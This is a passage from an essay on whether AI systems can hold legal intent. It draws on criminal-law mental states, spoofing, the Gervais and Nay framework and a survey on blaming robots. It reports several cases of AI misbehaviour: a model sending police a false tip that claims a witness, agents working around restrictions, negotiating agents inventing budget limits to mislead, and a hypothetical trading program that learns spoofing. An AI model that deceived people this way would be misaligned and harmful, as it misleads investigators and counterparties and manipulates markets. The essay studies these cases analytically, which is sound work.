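Anthropic also offers a general explanation for most of the behaviour in its October report. According to Fortune, it says the model shows "persistence", working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That explanation does not fit the tip well, because the model's instructions contained no restriction on forms.

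### How criminal law grades mental states

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, distinguishes four grades of guilty mental state. Suppose four people each send the police a false tip naming the same innocent man, and the police arrest him.

The first sender acts with purpose, because she wants him arrested. The second sender acts with knowledge, because he is practically certain that the police will make the arrest, although he only wants to win a bet about how fast they respond. The third is reckless, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He realises that there is a serious risk of an arrest and sends the tip anyway, as a joke. The fourth is negligent, because she thinks the website is part of a game and never considers an arrest, although any reasonable person would have.

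The first three grades depend on what the sender wanted or realised, while negligence depends on how the sender compares with a reasonable person. A court could therefore hold a machine to a standard of care without deciding whether it believes anything, but it could not conclude from a breach of that standard that the machine acted with purpose.

English law uses "intention" more broadly than Bratman does. A man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance does not aim to kill the passengers. But under the jury direction from *R v Woollin*, jurors may find that he intended their deaths if he knew that they were virtually certain to die. So a verdict that someone intended a result does not always mean that he had settled on bringing it about.

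The law agrees with the philosophers that a person can intend an outcome he is unlikely to achieve. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target. The intention quotient would be hard to apply to him, because it treats evidence as inconclusive when the agent has little influence over the outcome. A person can also be guilty of attempting the impossible, for example by trying to murder someone who has already died. The law judges him by what he believes the situation to be, so a program with a badly mistaken picture of the world could in principle intend a crime it had no chance of committing.

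Conditional intentions are harder to classify. In *Holloway v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected a carjacker's argument that he lacked the required intent because he would have killed the driver only if the driver had refused to hand over the keys. The ruling does not settle whether a trained program, whose policy consists entirely of instructions about what to do if something happens, conditionally intends everything in that policy. The carjacker had a plan that covered a refusal, whereas people disagree about whether Peacocke's Body, which has an entry for every possible refusal, has any plans at all.

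### Is intent hidden?

The trial judge in *R v Moloney* told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see his intent. They had to work it out from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. When the case reached the House of Lords, Lord Bridge advised judges not to explain what intent means and to rely on the jury's good sense.

The trial judge's remark suggests that an intention is a hidden state, which jurors infer from conduct much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Someone who follows Anscombe can object that we seldom need to infer an intention. When Anna runs down the platform with a ticket in her hand, shouting to the guard to hold the door, we can see that she is trying to catch the train. On this view, her intention shows in how her actions fit together and in the answer she would give if we asked why she was running.

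An actress filming a scene might run and shout in the same way. The critic can reply that we only have to look further and notice the cameras. A harder case for the critic is someone who has decided to rob a bank next week but has done nothing about it yet. Under English law he is not guilty of attempted robbery, because an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", but he still has the intention. Many intentions are visible in what people do, but some exist before the person has done anything that shows them.

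Conduct is a less reliable guide to intention with a language model, so the false tip is weaker evidence of an intention to deceive than the same words from a person. Jurors share their senses and much of their common sense with a human defendant, so if a man writes that he recalls seeing someone near the scene, they can assume he knows whether he saw anyone. They can't assume this about a model, which has learned from a great deal of text by and about witnesses and may write a witness's sentence because the form calls for one.

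On the other hand, investigators can examine a model's internal states while it writes the tip, which the judge said a jury could not do with a man. They can also rerun the situation many times with small changes, much as air accident investigators recreate a flight in a simulator.

### Crimes that depend on the reason

Some acts are offences only if the person had a particular intention. An example is spoofing, which in American law means placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before it goes through. A spoofer who owns shares might place a large order to buy more. Other traders take this as a sign of demand, and the price rises. He then sells his shares at the higher price and cancels the order. Honest traders also cancel orders when they change their minds, so cancellation alone doesn't prove spoofing.

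Suppose a bank uses reinforcement learning to train a program to make money, and the program learns to place large orders and cancel them. Nobody at the bank planned this. The American regulator's guidance is that recklessness is not enough for spoofing, so carelessness by the bank's staff would not make them spoofers. Unless we can say whether the program placed its orders intending to cancel them, the bank can't check for spoofing before it starts using the program, and the regulator can't prove spoofing afterwards. Firms might even prefer programs to human traders for this reason. Fraud and predatory pricing raise the same problem, since both depend on what someone meant to achieve.

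A definition for programs could follow distinctions that lawyers already make:

- Direct intent covers what the program acts in order to bring about, which here is a profit.
- Means-end intent covers whatever it brings about as a step towards that aim, such as the rise in price. An English court applied this idea to a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.
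- Oblique intent covers side effects that the program expects to be virtually certain if it succeeds, such as losses for the traders who bought at the higher price.
- Ulterior intent covers a further act that it is going to perform later, which here is cancelling the order.

These definitions are easiest to apply to a program that predicts the results of its actions, because we can look up what it expected. A program that learned as the Atari player did only estimates the value of each action. We could still test it in a simulated market where other traders ignore large orders. An honest buyer would still have the same reason to place an order there, but a spoofer would have none.

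A look-up table could pass or fail this test like any other program, so a definition can be good enough for classifying trading programs in law even if philosophers still disagree about which of them have intentions.

### Where the law can do without machine intent

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay regard legal intent as a tool for deciding who is bound by an agreement, who is to blame and who should bear a risk. They argue that it was never simply a report on anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. American statutes also allow software to form a contract that no person has reviewed. The intent comes from the decision to use the software for such transactions, so nobody has to ask whether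 the software meant what it offered.

Gervais and Nay treat harm to other people similarly. A court can examine how a company designed a chatbot and whether the harm was foreseeable, without deciding whether the chatbot wanted anything. They compare this with the law on animals. The owner of a dog known to be dangerous is liable if it bites someone, and the court doesn't have to find that the dog had a guilty mind.

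They also report two experiments on how AI agents behave. In the first, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the researchers introduced four kinds of failure: missing software, permission errors, conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild, apparently because facing all four led it to abandon its whole approach and try a new one.

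Courts treat this sort of persistence as evidence of purpose in people, and it makes attributing a goal to the agent more useful for predicting its behaviour. Someone who thinks intentions are inner states would also want to know what made the agent persist, and the researchers could not learn that from its actions and written reasoning alone.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, one trying to keep the cost down and the other to raise revenue. They reached agreement every time, but they also invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. These inventions are better candidates for intentional deception than the police tip, because a buyer who makes the seller believe in a low budget may pay less, whereas convincing detectives that its witness was real would not have helped Claude Haiku 4.5 with its task.

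Criminal law is the hard case for Gervais and Nay because it uses intent to justify punishment. They refuse to attribute criminal intent to an AI system, since punishment requires someone who can be blamed and sanctioned in a morally meaningful way. They look instead at the people who release the system. Developers may be reckless if they know that it pursues its objectives in ways they can't fully control and they use it in a dangerous setting without safeguards. Legislatures could also make it an offence to create such a risk, even if no harm follows. In a case like the police tip, this approach would focus on what the people running the test knew about the model and what precautions they took.

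This works for offences that require only recklessness, but not for spoofing, where someone must have intended to cancel the order. If nobody at the bank intended that, the only options are to change the offence, accept the innocent explanation, or find some sense in which the program intended to cancel.

For cases in which a court might treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

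- how far the system chooses its own actions;
- whether it persists in its goal;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

The first two factors are at least evidence about the system's aims, but the last two are only reasons to hold someone responsible for what it did. A chatbot doesn't acquire an intention when its owner starts offering it to children, or lose one when a researcher works out how it operates. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they do not establish intent "metaphysically", and that the same system might meet the standard in a civil case and fail it in a criminal one. If having an intention is a fact about the system, it can't depend on the type of case.

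The law's refusal to attribute intent to something also doesn't settle whether it has intentions. A dog may intend to bite the postman even though only its owner can be held liable. Conversely, courts convict corporations by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, which Gervais and Nay call a legal fiction. The fiction is often useful, but a rule that lets a court proceed as if something were true is not evidence that it is true.

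### What people say about a guilty robot

The concept of intention comes from everyday life, so ordinary people might seem better judges of it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people attribute guilty mental states to machines. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks and kept 513 after excluding those who answered too fast or failed an attention check.

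Each participant read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot "which can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended either with a dry season in which many people fell ill, or with heavy rain that diluted the fertiliser so that nobody did. About 43 people read each of the twelve versions. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether he knew he would pollute the water, and whether he wanted to.

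They judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Their judgements depended most on whether Jarvis had known about the pollution. They generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company, but they did still blame it. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it did no harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that, once there are victims, people may be wary of letting the responsible humans escape blame.

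Participants also attributed knowledge to the robot much as they did to the human. When they were then offered weaker descriptions, such as that the robot "knew" in quotation marks or merely had information, they were unwilling to switch to a metaphorical sense. However, the story had told half of them outright that "Jarvis knows this", so they may have agreed partly because they accepted what they had read.

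Participants rated whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, which was the closest the experiment came to a direct question about intention. The average answer was below the midpoint of the scale in every version, even when Jarvis knew what the fertiliser would do. Participants seem to have distinguished what Jarvis aimed at from what he merely foresaw, for both the robot and the human.

Stuart and Kneer also review other studies, with mixed results. In one, people were as willing to attribute lies and deceptive intentions to robots as to humans. In others, about 60 per cent of participants denied that a particular robot had a mind, and people were reluctant to attribute artistic intentions to AI systems, even when they accepted that the results could be art. If opinion decided whether a machine had intentions, the answer would depend partly on which kind of intention researchers asked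 about.

Stuart and Kneer suspect that people correctly recognise that a robot pursues a goal, but then infer mental states it doesn't have. The ratings can't show that this inference is mistaken, because that depends on which account of mental states is right and perhaps on how the robot works, which the story barely describes.

What people say is still good evidence of what they mean by "intention". If nobody would apply the word to someone who had made no choice, a definition that applied it to such a person would probably be wrong. But people can agree on what a word means and still apply it wrongly. Twelve jurors may all believe that a man pushed his brother down the stairs on purpose, and a recording may then show that he slipped. Similarly, if Claude Haiku 4.5 turned out to fill in a bakery's form exactly as it filled in the police form, with no sign that it distinguished a detective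 from a baker, the public would be wrong to say that it had set out to mislead the police, even if everyone agreed.
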